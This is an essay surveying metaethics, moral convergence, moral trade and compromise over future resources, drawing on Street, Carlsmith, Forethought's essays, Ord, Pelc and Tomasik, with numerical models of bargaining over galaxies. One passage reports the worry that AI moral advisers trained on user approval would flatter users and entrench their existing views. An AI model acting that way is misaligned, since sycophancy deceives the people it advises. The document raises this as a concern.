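The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that the values people start with strongly affect the conclusions they reach through reflection. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) she argued that natural selection shaped our basic values. People care for their children and return favours because ancestors who did so left more descendants. If humans had evolved to be more like lions, men might feel it was right to kill another man's offspring, and mothers might not blame them.

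Street then asked realists how this process relates to moral truth. If the two are unrelated, our values could be even roughly correct only by a remarkable coincidence. Reflection could not easily correct them, because people test their values against other values that evolution also shaped. If realists instead say that selection favoured certain values because they were true, they have to show that this explains human values better than the simpler account that those values helped people survive and reproduce. Street thinks they cannot. Some realists answer that the general ability to reason evolved for other purposes, but that people can use it to discover moral truths, as they do mathematical ones.

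Street concluded that value depends on the attitudes of the people who value things. On her view, people have reason to do whatever follows from their own values once they have corrected their factual and logical mistakes. She accepts that a perfectly coherent Caligula, who valued torture above everything else, would have reason to torture. Humans mostly start with values much closer to each other's than to this imaginary Caligula's, so Street's view allows for considerable human agreement. But it does not guarantee that people would agree on everything that determines how good the future is.

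In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith examines the view that people should value whatever an ideal version of themselves would value. He argues that even one person could reach different values depending on whether they reflect alone or with others, for a year or a million years, with their present mind or a greatly enhanced one. Their present values may not determine which of these processes is right. Carlsmith also imagines "Galaxy Joe", a version of himself with enormously greater intelligence and understanding. If Galaxy Joe wanted things that Carlsmith finds bizarre or repellent, it is unclear why Carlsmith should defer to him. Carlsmith thinks that people cannot leave the whole decision to an ideal self, because they have to choose which changes in themselves to trust.

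If he is right, a person may not have a single idealised view, in which case it is hard to say what it would mean for two people's idealised views to match.

### The argument that convergence is unlikely either way

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that widespread convergence is unlikely whether or not realism is true. The first half of their argument supposes that it is:

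1. The correct moral view does not depend on what people want, so it may be far from their present preferences. It would probably strike most people as very weird, and even alien.
2. Either moral beliefs necessarily motivate the people who hold them, or they do not.
3. If they do, people may avoid learning moral truths that would lead them to act against their own interests.
4. If they do not, people may learn the truth and carry on as before.
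5. Either way, the correct view may not guide what people do, even if everyone is able to discover it.

The two possibilities in the second step are called *internalism* and *externalism*. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely believes stealing is wrong will be at least somewhat more averse to it, other things being equal. Externalists think that a person could sincerely believe this and be no less inclined to steal. MacAskill and Moorhouse find both patterns in attitudes to charity. Some people dislike being lectured about their duty to give, perhaps because they fear being convinced, while others are convinced and still do not give.

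The first step needs more support than it gets. If moral facts are independent of what people want, the two could be far apart, but they need not be. Street's evolutionary story gives a reason to expect a gap, since natural selection did not shape human desires to match moral truths. But if that story is right, people are also less likely to discover those truths. Someone who, like Parfit, trusts careful thinkers to discover them will probably think that people already know some important ones, such as that suffering is bad, and will expect the full truth to look less alien. The truth about digital minds or the use of galaxies could still be strange, since people have the least practice forming intuitions about these subjects, and much of the future's value may lie there.

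The third step also seems more plausible for a person than for a civilisation. To avoid an unwelcome truth, people need some idea of what it is, and they have to avoid everyone who already believes it. A reluctant donor can do this for an evening, but a whole society would have to keep it up for generations, including among young people with less to lose.

Internalism also has weaker forms that allow people to hold a moral belief without acting on it. Smith held that someone who believes she is morally required to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, argued that Smith's defence of even this claim fails. If Smith is right, a shared moral belief is guaranteed to motivate people only if they are practically rational. Someone who is motivated may still have stronger motives to do something else.

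MacAskill and Moorhouse think convergence is more likely if moral realism is true. They allow that reflection could give people a new desire to promote the good *de dicto*, but they claim this is far from guaranteed.

The second half of the argument supposes that there are no mind-independent moral facts, and concentrates on *subjectivism*, which bases what is better on people's own preferences:

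1. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another if I prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that society comes to share my current preferences. But people's preferences conflict, partly because each person cares far more about avoiding starvation than about other people avoiding it.
2. On a more sophisticated version, the better outcome is the one that an idealised version of me would prefer. Convergence then depends on whether different people's ways of idealising themselves lead to the same place.
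3. They might if there were one objectively correct way to do it. But people usually become subjectivists because they doubt that anything about morality is objectively correct, and it would be odd for them to make an exception here.
4. If the right way to reflect depends on each person's own preferences, people have to settle a large number of questions about what to value and how to reflect. There is little reason to expect everyone to settle them identically.
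5. If the target is narrow, disagreement on only a few of these questions can cost each side most of the value it hoped for.

Some philosophers count subjectivism as a mild form of realism, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not discuss every way to reject realism. They suggest that readers who find the distinction confusing ask whether humans, aliens and AIs would all converge on the same moral view under the right conditions, or only beings with similar starting points. Readers can then ask whether they would endorse the view these beings converged on.

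### Two utilitarians who want different futures

MacAskill and Moorhouse call the unsettled questions *free parameters*. In science, a free parameter is a quantity that a theory leaves open, so someone has to supply its value. In their main example, two people reflect for a long time and both become classical utilitarians. Call them Ada and Ben. They agree that the best future is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain.

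People who want to maximise pleasure still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences contain the most of it. Those experiences could include some that nobody has ever had, and perhaps some that no human could have while remaining the same person. Suppose Ada decides that the greatest pleasure is a deep serenity and Ben decides that it is a wild elation, and neither has made a factual or logical mistake. Each thinks that resources spent on the other's favourite experience produce only 5% as much value. If Ada decides how to use all the galaxies, the future is as good as possible in her view, but only 5% as good as possible in Ben's.

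Ada and Ben may not be able to simply measure the pleasure. In a passage quoted in a note to Forethought's essay, Parfit says that the pleasures of satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music, solving an intellectual problem and knowing that one's child is happy have no distinctive quality in common. If he was right, there may be no single quantity to measure, and Ada and Ben have to decide how to weigh different kinds of pleasure against each other. If there are no objective facts about value, the experiences themselves don't determine how to weigh them.

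They could instead measure how strongly each experience attracts the person having it. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that people value some experiences that do not attract them in this way, such as intense exercise and sad films. This is a good answer for most people but a weaker one for hedonists like Ada and Ben, who can say that exercise and sad films are good only insofar as they eventually bring pleasure. But the proposal also has trouble with drugs, which people can crave powerfully even when they no longer enjoy them. Ada and Ben would therefore have to agree on which attractions count as pleasure, which is close to the question they were trying to avoid.

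The example depends heavily on the 5% figure. If Ada thought elation was 80% as good as serenity, Ben's future would be mostly great by her standards, and their disagreement would matter much less. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on their claim that value per unit of resources is fat-tailed. If that claim is false, the remaining disagreements could be fairly harmless.

Most people are not utilitarians, so they have even more to settle. They need to know whether anything besides welfare is good, how to trade different goods against each other, and exactly how fast the returns to each good diminish. People also have to decide how to reflect, including how to resolve conflicts among their own preferences, how much to trust an intuition when a simpler theory contradicts it, and how far they are willing to move from their present values.

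If two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 such questions, and the questions are independent, they have only about a 12% chance of agreeing on all 20. But the questions may not be independent. A single principle could settle many of them, and people who accepted it would agree on all of those. Much of the pessimism comes from assuming independence, as it does in the model where value is a product of independent factors.

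### Where the argument can be resisted

A subjectivist could accept that some ways of reflecting are objectively better than others. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this conflicts with the reasons for being a subjectivist, but the conflict is fairly weak. A person can doubt that there are moral facts and still think that false beliefs and contradictions make anyone's reasoning worse. Smith's original project depended on such a position. However, the standards nearly everyone accepts leave more than one moral view open. The woman who cares about her dog could make her desires coherent by caring about all animals, or by caring only about the animals she knows. A standard that required the first would already contain a moral judgement, so people would dispute it.

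Another possibility is that people learn the value of an experience by having it. Pain is the usual model, since it is hard to imagine someone being in intense pain without thinking so. On the view MacAskill and Moorhouse call *meta-ethical hedonism*, goodness is a property of experiences that we are directly aware of, and having a good experience makes a person more likely to believe that it is good. This would draw people, aliens, and AIs capable of having experiences towards the truth from any starting point. Ada and Ben could then settle their dispute by trying both serenity and elation.

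MacAskill and Moorhouse think this view has some merit but that nobody should be confident in it. The people who need to compare the best experiences may be unable to have them, just as a bat cannot find out what it is like to be human without ceasing to be a bat. Even if having an experience reveals that it is good, people might still disagree about how much better one experience is than another, especially when different kinds of minds have them.

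People might also reach a near-best future with less agreement. Some readers of MacAskill and Moorhouse's drafts expected that, after reflection, they would want other people to get what they want too. If most people came to feel this way, each person's ideal future would leave room for everyone else's. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this is a reason to expect convergence even without moral facts, but they doubt that people can predict it. So much reflection would make both parties extraordinarily different, so they compare these readers to a six-year-old who is confident that a classmate will be their best friend forever. The comparison is apt, but it also counts against confident predictions that people's views will move apart.

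MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume, without much defence, that reflection is how people would discover moral truths if there are any. People might instead recognise value through emotion, or through a moral sense that works more like perception than argument. Meta-ethical hedonism, for example, makes direct experience a source of moral knowledge. If people learn moral truths in one of these ways, long chains of reasoning could lead them away from the truth, and a failure to agree after reflecting would not show that they could never agree. Anyone who wanted convergence would have to find out which method works and help people use it.

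### What could superintelligent advisers settle?

Ethics may be too hard for humans. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because they can barely do philosophy at all. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will very probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human, and will come up with arguments no human would have thought of. Each person could then run billions of simulations of their own reflection, each lasting millions of simulated years and starting from different assumptions.

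Such advice could remove two large sources of disagreement: mistaken factual beliefs and what MacAskill and Moorhouse call transparent errors, which are mistakes in reasoning that people recognise as soon as someone points them out. If these account for most moral disagreement today, good advice could bring people's moral views much closer together. In the case of Ada and Ben, an AI could work out how to produce the most serenity or the most elation from a given amount of energy. But it could not tell them which to produce unless there is a fact about which is better.

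Advice could also push people further apart. Some will choose advisers with different training and personalities. Some may stay roughly as they are, while others upload their minds to computers and redesign themselves in many different ways. Two people who began with similar values could end up with less in common than any two humans have now.

Many people may not want open-ended advice. Politicians tend to choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is mistaken. Future people could ask an AI to reason within the limits of their religion, or on the assumption that only biological humans matter. Forethought's essay also gives the example of someone buying a birthday present for their partner. They may suspect that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they would see no reason to favour their partner over a stranger and would spend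 the money differently. Most people would buy the present anyway. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good *de dicto* senseless, expect their views to survive it, or regard their idealised self as an undesirable stranger.

An ideal self might try to explain its conclusions, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this would often work. They compare it to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. A patient adviser might do better than they suggest by starting from what the priest already believes and moving in small steps, each of which he accepts. But the adviser would choose the order of the steps, and that order could affect what the priest ends up believing.

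Training such an adviser is also a problem. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse saw no strong reason why AIs could not engage in genuine moral reasoning, but he thought it reasonable to worry that they would only tell people what they want to hear. A skill is much easier to train when there are plenty of uncontroversial right answers to learn from, and people often disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like. An AI that learned to please its users could give each of them a more sophisticated defence of what they already believed, entrenching the disagreements it was meant to resolve.

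### The range of opinion

In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Tremlett (2025) invited five people to debate such questions in writing with users of the Effective Altruism Forum. MacAskill wrote that he was fairly sceptical of convergence and that nobody should "bank on it". The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked what he meant by "convergence", since a society could come to share values through forces that have nothing to do with good reasons. MacAskill replied that he meant only convergence that is both accurate and motivating.

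Tremlett worried that people might converge on a bad moral view. He suggested that religions that seek converts and forbid their members to follow other faiths may spread at the expense of more tolerant ones. If moral views compete in the same way, any view the world has converged on is more likely to be extreme and closed to change.

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher and a subjectivist, expected people to agree that unnecessary suffering is bad and worth preventing when doing so takes little sacrifice, but to keep disagreeing about population ethics, which beings are conscious, and whether nature has value in itself. He was nearly certain that creating happy beings for their own sake has no value, and he expected to give up other intuitions before that one. A user called OscarD thought this intuition should be open to revision, and wondered how anyone could be so sure of it given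 how limited human minds are and how much subtler post-human ethics might be. Their exchange illustrates a choice that the method of reflection leaves open, which is what intuitions to hold fixed.

OscarD also made the most developed case for convergence. He predicted that once almost nobody eats them, people will no longer have a motive to excuse how farms treated animals. He expected education and culture to become more uniform around the world, although national values moved apart for much of the period since 1981. His most original suggestion was that future people might take their own fallibility so seriously that they stop relying on their intuitions. They could survey everyone's moral views every year and defer to the result, so that people would act alike even if their intuitions still differed.

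Relying on a survey of people's intuitions could produce widespread agreement, but the agreement would be accurate only if those intuitions tended towards the truth. This approach would also appeal more to realists than to subjectivists. Other people's intuitions may be evidence about a moral fact, if there is one, but they are much less informative if what is good for a person depends on that person's own idealised preferences. OscarD agreed that nobody should count on convergence.

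The AI researcher and grantmaker Tyler John was far more pessimistic. Asked how likely people in general were to converge on what is right, he gave an off-the-cuff estimate of about 2.4 in a million. He started with a 1 in 10,000 chance that some kind of realism he does not understand is true. He multiplied this by a 20% chance that conditions would allow convergence, a 30% chance that it would happen before other values became fixed, and a 40% chance that people would be strongly motivated by the result. The figure is low mainly because John almost rules out realism. Someone who gave realism a 30% chance of being true and accepted his other numbers would put the chance of convergence at about 0.7%.

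MacAskill said he always expects subjectivists to hold views like John's and is confused that they never do. John thought their best defence was a Kantian one: if everyone values reasoning, there are few kinds of reasoning to choose from, and reasoning leads to definite conclusions, then everyone who reasons well will reach the same moral view. John rejected all three premises.

John was less pessimistic about agreement within a minority. When MacAskill pressed him in the symposium, he allowed a 1 in 30 chance that hedonists who know all the facts would mostly agree with each other. If a twentieth of the elite became such hedonists, people who shared his values would control about 1/600 of all resources in expectation. He stressed that he was making the numbers up, but a share of that size would give the minority something to bargain with. Another participant, David Manheim, pointed out that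 a negotiated future could contain a great deal of moral value even if people's values never converged.

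## How could a minority with the right values succeed by trade?

If most people never reach the correct moral view, those who do will need to bargain with everyone else. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse compare them to a multimillionaire who wants every known Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, and some museums and sentimental owners will refuse to sell, but he could still get most of the coins because he wants them far more than nearly everyone else does. A minority with the right values could get most of what it wants in the same way, as long as others care less about those things and it has something to offer them.

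### Ord's idea of moral trade

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defined moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In the central cases, each party thinks the exchange makes the world better or helps them meet their moral duties. Two charities that swap a car for a website may both think the world is better for it, but this is ordinary trade because it depends on their different needs. Ord does count trades where one side gains only money or convenience, such as a vegetarian paying someone to stop eating meat.

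In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants to reduce the suffering of farmed animals, and Paul gives 10% of his income to fight global poverty. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally and eats meat mainly for convenience. Victoria cares about poverty but gives only about $100 a year to fight it. Without changing each other's minds, they agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he becomes a vegetarian. Paul thinks several hundred dollars a year for the poor is well worth the inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her impact on animal suffering at a modest cost.

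Even direct opponents can trade. For example, if Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity, their gifts would cancel out. They can instead agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both support. Oxfam's work is a moral public good, which Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) defines as something many people want to exist for moral reasons.

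The deal can still work if the two sides disagree somewhat about the facts. Suppose Rebecca and Christopher each believe their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Each then sees the two opposing gifts as equivalent to a gift of $500 to their own side. They will still prefer to give $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as in their campaign.

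Moral trade suits consequentialists, who judge acts by their results and usually don't mind who causes them. Deontologists, who think people have duties that don't depend only on results, can't agree to break those duties as part of a deal. But a deontologist who refuses to eat meat because it is wrong to make animals suffer presumably also cares, at least a little, whether other people make them suffer. Virtue ethicists might object that someone who gives up meat only as part of a bargain isn't being compassionate. Ord replies that, according to Aristotle, people become just by doing just things, so the new habit could eventually make that person more compassionate.

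Deontologists may even be the better trading partners, because many of them think it is wrong to break a promise. Under most forms of consequentialism, Victoria should stop paying once Paul has done his part if nobody can enforce the deal and her reputation would not suffer. This complicates the second route, because total utilitarians, its usual example, are consequentialists, and other groups would have good reason to demand guarantees from them.

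### Trust and bad incentives

Ord considers lack of trust the main practical obstacle to moral trade. A customer can see the greengrocer hand over the apples, but Victoria can't watch Paul eat every meal. Friends can ask each other whether they are keeping to the deal. Strangers could check each other's donation receipts every year, or each put down a deposit that they lose if they cheat.

It is harder to establish what people would have done without the deal, which Ord calls the problem of counterfactual trust. Paul has to believe that Victoria would not have given the money anyway, and she has to believe that he was not about to give up meat. They may not even know what they themselves would have done, and this becomes harder to judge the longer the deal lasts. People also have a reason to misstate their plans, because someone who already intends to become a vegetarian can keep quiet and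 wait for an offer.

Someone might also take up eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian will pay them to stop, which resembles extortion but is milder. Ord expects such incentives to reduce the benefits of moral trade without making it harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought the offers did more harm than good. But each offer could be worth making to the person making it even if the practice as a whole did harm, because that person gets the benefit of the one deal, while the incentive affects everyone who hears that such deals are available.

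MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligent AI to remove much of this friction. AI delegates could spend as long as necessary looking for deals that benefit everyone, and people could sign unbreakable contracts, which would mostly solve the problem of cheating. But such a contract would not show what Paul would have done without it.

### Would people accept such deals?

Ord finds strikingly little moral trade in the world today, though there are examples. In the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Ralph Nader in closely fought states swap votes with supporters of Al Gore in safe ones. Moral trade may be rare because most people find it distasteful to bargain over their principles.

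In *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025), Krzysztof Pelc, a political scientist at Oxford, tested whether people would accept moral trades in two survey experiments with more than 4,300 Americans. Participants imagined that they had $100 for their own political cause and had met an opponent with $100 for the other side. They could let both donations go ahead, or agree to send both to a neutral charity, such as a children's hospital. In the first experiment, 86.2% accepted the deal when the dispute was between Democrats and Republicans, and 73% when it was over abortion. In the second, Pelc tried to make the deal less attractive by surveying only Democrats and Republicans, in the final days of the 2024 presidential campaign, and offering public parks as the neutral cause. About 83% still accepted.

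When Pelc asked participants in the first experiment for their main reservation, a quarter said they did not trust the other person to keep the deal. About 16% thought people should not make deals based on political or moral beliefs, and 8% felt they would be betraying their own. Some participants had first read about members of Congress trading votes, which Pelc expected to make moral trade seem normal, but it made them less willing to accept the deal.

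In the second experiment, 78% of strong partisans accepted, compared with 88% of moderates. Pelc's mathematical model suggests one reason. If two opposing donations cancel out, a deal that both people keep is worth the same to them however strongly they feel about politics, because neither party loses ground and the charity gains $200. But stronger feelings make cheating more tempting and being cheated worse. Pelc adds that both sides have a reason to exaggerate how much they care, so that the other side thinks it is getting more in return.

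These results show that most people don't reject the idea of moral trade, but not that they would go through with it, because the choices were hypothetical. In 2012, the tax law professor Eric Zolt tried to run a real version called Repledge, a website that would have matched donations to one party against donations to the other and sent the money to charity. It closed before any trades were made. Ord suspected legal problems, while Pelc reports that the project lacked funds. A retitled version of the paper, Pelc's *Moral Trade Under Polarization*, suggests that trading may make people more tolerant of their opponents, but in the 2025 draft this effect was not statistically significant.

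### Compromise instead of a fight

If Victoria and Paul fail to reach a deal, each keeps their own money and habits. But without a deal, groups with different hopes for the long-run future might fight for control, and the winner might take everything. Brian Tomasik (2013) argued in *Gains from Trade through Compromise* that such rivals usually do better by compromising.

In his main example, deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each group values complete victory at 100 and defeat at 0, and has a 50% chance of winning, so each expects 50 from fighting. Suppose the welfarists instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects, and preserve some of every species. The ecologists might find this about 60% as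 good as complete victory. Both sides then get 60 for certain instead of an average of 50, because each gives up what it minds losing least.

A weaker group also gains, but it doesn't get an equal share. Tomasik considers a case in which the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists 20%, so fighting is worth 80 to one and 20 to the other. He supposes that the best available compromises satisfy

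ecologists' score = 100 − (welfarists' score)² / 100.

To choose among these compromises, he uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with fighting. This gives the ecologists about 88 and the welfarists about 34.

Tomasik accepts that this kind of bargaining rewards power, and being right does not improve a group's position. If the welfarists were right, and their defeat was worth nothing and their victory was the best feasible future, compromise would raise the expected value of the future from 0.20 to 0.34, a large improvement but still well short of a mostly-great future.

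Compromise is especially attractive to people who would be satisfied with little. Someone who wants only one immortal copy of herself would much prefer a guarantee of that copy to a small chance of controlling every galaxy. Other people would rather gamble. For example, someone who thinks that the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size would prefer a coin toss for all matter to a guaranteed half, because half would give them only a quarter of the value.

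### What would groups trade in the long run?

Suppose each person cares about only one moral issue, and no two people care about the same one. Pelc argues that if trade were perfect, these people would do as well as a population that fully agreed, because each person could trade for everyone else's cooperation on their own issue.

Trade could plausibly work for promises that one person can keep all at once, such as avoiding meat, using only open-source software and never dropping litter. It doesn't work when people want the same resources for incompatible purposes. If 1,000 people with equal power want the same galaxies for 1,000 different purposes, each can expect about a thousandth of them, whereas if they agreed on one purpose, all the galaxies could serve it. Trade over resources can come close to replacing agreement only if the parties want different resources, or if one use of the same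 resources can satisfy several parties.

MacAskill and Moorhouse list several differences that could persist even in a technologically mature civilisation:

- **Which resources.** Some groups may want rocky planets that they can live on, while others want to preserve especially beautiful parts of the cosmos.
- **Where.** Some may care most about our own solar system, while others are just as happy with distant galaxies.
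- **When.** Some may want resources soon, perhaps to benefit people who are already alive, while others don't mind waiting.
- **At what risk.** It may be impossible to know whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group could take a smaller but safer share and leave the gamble to others.

Investors often trade because they disagree about what will happen. This reason for trade may become less important, because superintelligent advice could bring their forecasts closer together.

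Groups would probably need to strike these bargains early. Tomasik points out that the Virgo Supercluster, which contains our galaxy, is about 110 million light-years across. Representatives from its edge would take 55 million years to reach a meeting at the centre, and news of the outcome would take as long to get back. Nobody could easily check whether a distant galaxy was keeping its side of a bargain. He therefore thinks it would be easiest to agree on a division before anyone sends out the first probes. According to a note to Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse also mostly have in mind a period before widespread space settlement, when groups would trade claims to resources that nobody has reached yet.

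### Hybrid goods

MacAskill and Moorhouse call two moral views *resource-compatible* if a single use of resources would almost fully satisfy both, even if the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. They call such a shared use a *hybrid good*.

One example involves a hedonist, who values bliss, and an objective-list theorist, who thinks certain things are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. This theorist cares mainly about wisdom. Each would find a society nearly worthless if it had only what the other values, but both might be delighted with a society whose members are very blissful and very wise.

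Suppose two groups each control half of all resources, and both have linear values. If each uses its half to pursue its own ideal, each achieves 0.5 of what is possible by its own standards. If both consider a blissful and wise society 90% as good as their ideal, they can devote all resources to it and each achieve 0.9.

Hybrid goods can also help a small minority. Suppose that hedonists control 1% of resources and lovers of wisdom control 99%. Without trade, they achieve 0.01 and 0.99. The majority won't use the hybrid everywhere, because that would give it only 0.9. But if the hedonists hand over their 1%, the majority can devote 10% of all resources to the hybrid and the other 90% to pure wisdom. It then gets 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it is no worse off. The hedonists get 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, nine times what they could achieve alone.

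If adding the bliss reduced the value of those resources to the majority by only 1% instead of 10%, the majority could use the hybrid everywhere and still get 0.99. The hedonists would then get 0.9, which is a near-best future by their standards. These figures assume that the minority captures all of the gain, so real bargains would give it less. Even so, how well the minority does depends heavily on how much the majority loses by accommodating it.

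Trade may sometimes require the majority to give up very little. For example, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that most people might care little about the welfare of digital minds but be able to improve it at little expense. A minority that did care could then pay them to do so. An outcome that combines the ideals of both views is less likely if each ideal is very specific, because a small departure from either could lose most of its value.

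### Four ways to measure success

The argument that trade offers enormous gains can mean several things, and only some of them imply a near-best future. MacAskill and Moorhouse's discussion distinguishes:

1. **The gains available.** This is how much all the parties could gain if bargaining cost nothing and everyone kept their word.
2. **The gains realised.** Distrust, bad institutions or a ban on some kinds of deal could make these much smaller. People may also refuse a trade that would improve the world by their own standards, as when someone thinks carbon offsets do good but that it is wrong to buy them.
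3. **The gains to the correct view.** Two mistaken groups could make a deal that delights them both and does nothing for the people who are right.
4. **The final value of the world on the correct view.** This also depends on what its supporters controlled before trading and on what everyone else does.

How much a group gains from trade can differ greatly from how good the resulting future is. If hedonism is correct, the minority in the example with the 10% cost multiplies its success by nine, but the world is still worth only 0.09. A group with the correct view and 95% of all resources could reach a near-best future without trading, so it would have little left to gain.

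The final value is what ultimately matters, but anyone unsure which moral view is correct should also want most views to gain. Gains are difficult to add up across moral views, so a note to the Forethought essay suggests measuring each party's gain by the extra resources it would have needed to do equally well without trade. On this measure, the hedonists gained the equivalent of 8% of all resources, since they would have needed 9%, rather than their 1%, to achieve 0.09 alone.

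Trade can also make the world worse according to the correct moral view, because it guarantees an improvement only by the traders' own standards. Ord thinks widespread moral trade is unlikely to do this overall, because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. This is reassuring about poverty and farmed animals but less so about digital minds and distant galaxies, since views that are nearly right about familiar matters could still be badly wrong about unfamiliar ones.

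### What if nobody aims at the good?

Trade can increase a minority's influence, but it can't give influence to a view that nobody holds. If there were no hedonists in the earlier example, the lovers of wisdom would have no reason to add bliss to their society, even if they lost only 1% by doing so. The minority's members also need to agree with each other. If they split into 100 equal factions with different ideas of the best experience, each faction has only 0.01% of resources to bargain with. So some convergence is still necessary, unless society can reach a near-best future without anyone aiming for one.

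MacAskill and Moorhouse think that hitting a target as narrow as a near-best future by accident would be an extraordinary coincidence. But an apparent coincidence sometimes has an explanation. Sailors who care only about their wages may still bring a ship to the right island if they each have to do their job to get paid. Wings evolved more than once, although no animal was trying to evolve them, because flight helped animals survive and reproduce.

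Perhaps people who pursue what is best for themselves could make the whole future nearly as good as possible. Adam Smith observed that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker, not to their benevolence. The pursuit of private wealth has enriched humanity as a whole because people often gain by working together.

Trade between self-interested people benefits those who have something to offer in return. This leaves out beings who don't exist yet, and digital servants may have no way to bargain for better lives. Self-interested people could therefore create too few good lives, or a great many bad ones. Some things, such as nature, may also have value without being good for anyone.

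People may not get what is best even for themselves. Almost everyone can see why money is useful, but the best kind of life may be hard to identify and may not appeal to the people who could have it. For example, if hedonism about wellbeing is true, people might still refuse to turn themselves into machines for producing pleasant experiences.

MacAskill and Moorhouse describe one special case in which self-interest might be enough. In this case, the value of a future is the total wellbeing of everyone in it, and meta-ethical hedonism is true, so people learn what is good by experiencing it. People seeking the best life for themselves would then all be drawn towards the same experiences, and a world full of those experiences would be near-best.

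Even then, people would have to want enough of these experiences to use most of the available resources. They would also have to be able to have them. If only a very alien kind of mind can have the best experiences, a selfish person has no reason to create such a mind. A note to Forethought's essay suggests that people might stop caring about personal identity after reflection, and so be as happy for the alien mind to have the experience as to have it themselves. But people like that would be close to impartial, so this would hardly be self-interest producing the good by accident.

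### Can a minority be both right and powerful?

The second route could work even if only a few people discover the correct moral view and they aren't especially powerful. If power is spread fairly evenly and doesn't depend on who is right, 1% of people will have about 1% of the power. That may be enough if other groups want different things or can accommodate the minority without giving up much.

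Partial convergence is also easier to reach than widespread convergence, because fewer people have to arrive at the right values. Arguments or experiences that could convince most of the world would almost certainly convince one person in a hundred, and weaker ones might convince only that small minority. However, the minority would then have to bargain successfully.

The objection is stronger when the minority is tiny. MacAskill and Moorhouse's definition includes groups with as little as a millionth of all power. If everyone has linear values, and the hybrid is 90% as good as the minority's ideal, such a group could achieve a mostly-great future only if everyone else lost less than about two parts in a million by accommodating it. It would have a much better chance if most other people had satiable values and were willing to give up what they did not need.

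People who reach the correct view may also have less power than their numbers suggest, because they might be less ruthless than their rivals or might give their money away before the important bargaining begins. If only a few people hold power, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the correct view. For example, if one person in a hundred holds it and ten people chosen at random control everything, there is about a 90% chance that none of the ten holds it.

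## When do groups that care about near and distant things conflict over resources?

A minority with the right values gains most from trade when other people have little use for what it wants. This could happen if the groups differ in how much they care about distant things. People with *near-concern values* care mainly about what is close to them in space, time or relationship, such as their own planet, community or century. People with *distant-concern values* give events in a remote galaxy, or a billion years from now, the same weight as events nearby. If the first group wants only the Earth and the second would be happy with everything else, they have little reason to fight over resources.

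### The easy division

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes a larger version of the bargain between environmentalists and total utilitarians. In this version, most people hold common-sense moral views and turn the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, while a smaller group of utilitarians settles all the other galaxies humanity can reach. The utilitarians give up only one galaxy in about 20 billion, and the majority still has far more room than its utopia needs.

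Moorhouse described people like this majority in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. They would consider the future great if their own "neck of the woods" was how they wanted it and the rest of the future contained nothing they found morally repugnant. They accept that other people's values will guide almost everything that happens. But dividing resources this way fails if they also want distant resources, or if they abhor what other people plan to do with those resources.

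### How little must the majority want?

If everyone starts with a share of everything, a majority with common-sense views will own most of the distant galaxies, and the minority will have to trade for them. The following model, which does not come from Forethought's essays, shows how many the minority could get.

Suppose the minority holds a share s of everything, including the home galaxy and G distant galaxies, and values all galaxies equally. The majority holds the rest and values the home galaxy as much as W distant ones.

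1. The minority starts with sG distant galaxies.
2. It offers to sell its share of the home galaxy. The most the majority would pay is sW distant galaxies.
3. The minority therefore ends up with at most sG + sW distant galaxies, which is a fraction s + sW/G of the total.

If s is 0.1% and G is 20 billion, the minority starts with 20 million distant galaxies. If W = G, the majority cares as much about the Milky Way as about all the other galaxies combined. The minority can then sell its thousandth of the Milky Way for up to another 20 million galaxies. Even with a majority this attached to its home, trade at most doubles the minority's share of the distant galaxies, to 0.2%.

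The minority can get all the distant galaxies only if W/G is at least (1 − s)/s, or 999, which means the majority must value the Milky Way about a thousand times as much as everything else combined. If value is linear, half of the galaxies would be enough for a mostly-great future, provided the minority used them perfectly, but getting half still requires a ratio of 499.

| Minority's share at the start | W/G needed to get half the distant galaxies | W/G needed to get all of them |
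|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 9 |
| 1% | 49 | 99 |
| 0.1% | 499 | 999 |
| One in a million | 499,999 | 999,999 |

These figures assume that the majority gives up as much as it would be willing to for the minority's part of the Milky Way. This might happen if the majority's members bid against each other. If they bargained as a bloc and kept half the gains, the ratios would have to be about twice as high.

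Another assumption of the model is that each extra distant galaxy is worth as much to the majority as the one before. The outlook is much better if the majority wants only a limited number. Suppose its members would like a million distant galaxies in total and have no use for more. They could give up the rest without losing anything they want, and the minority would get 99.995% of the total. With or without such a limit, the easy division requires a majority that wants almost nothing far away.

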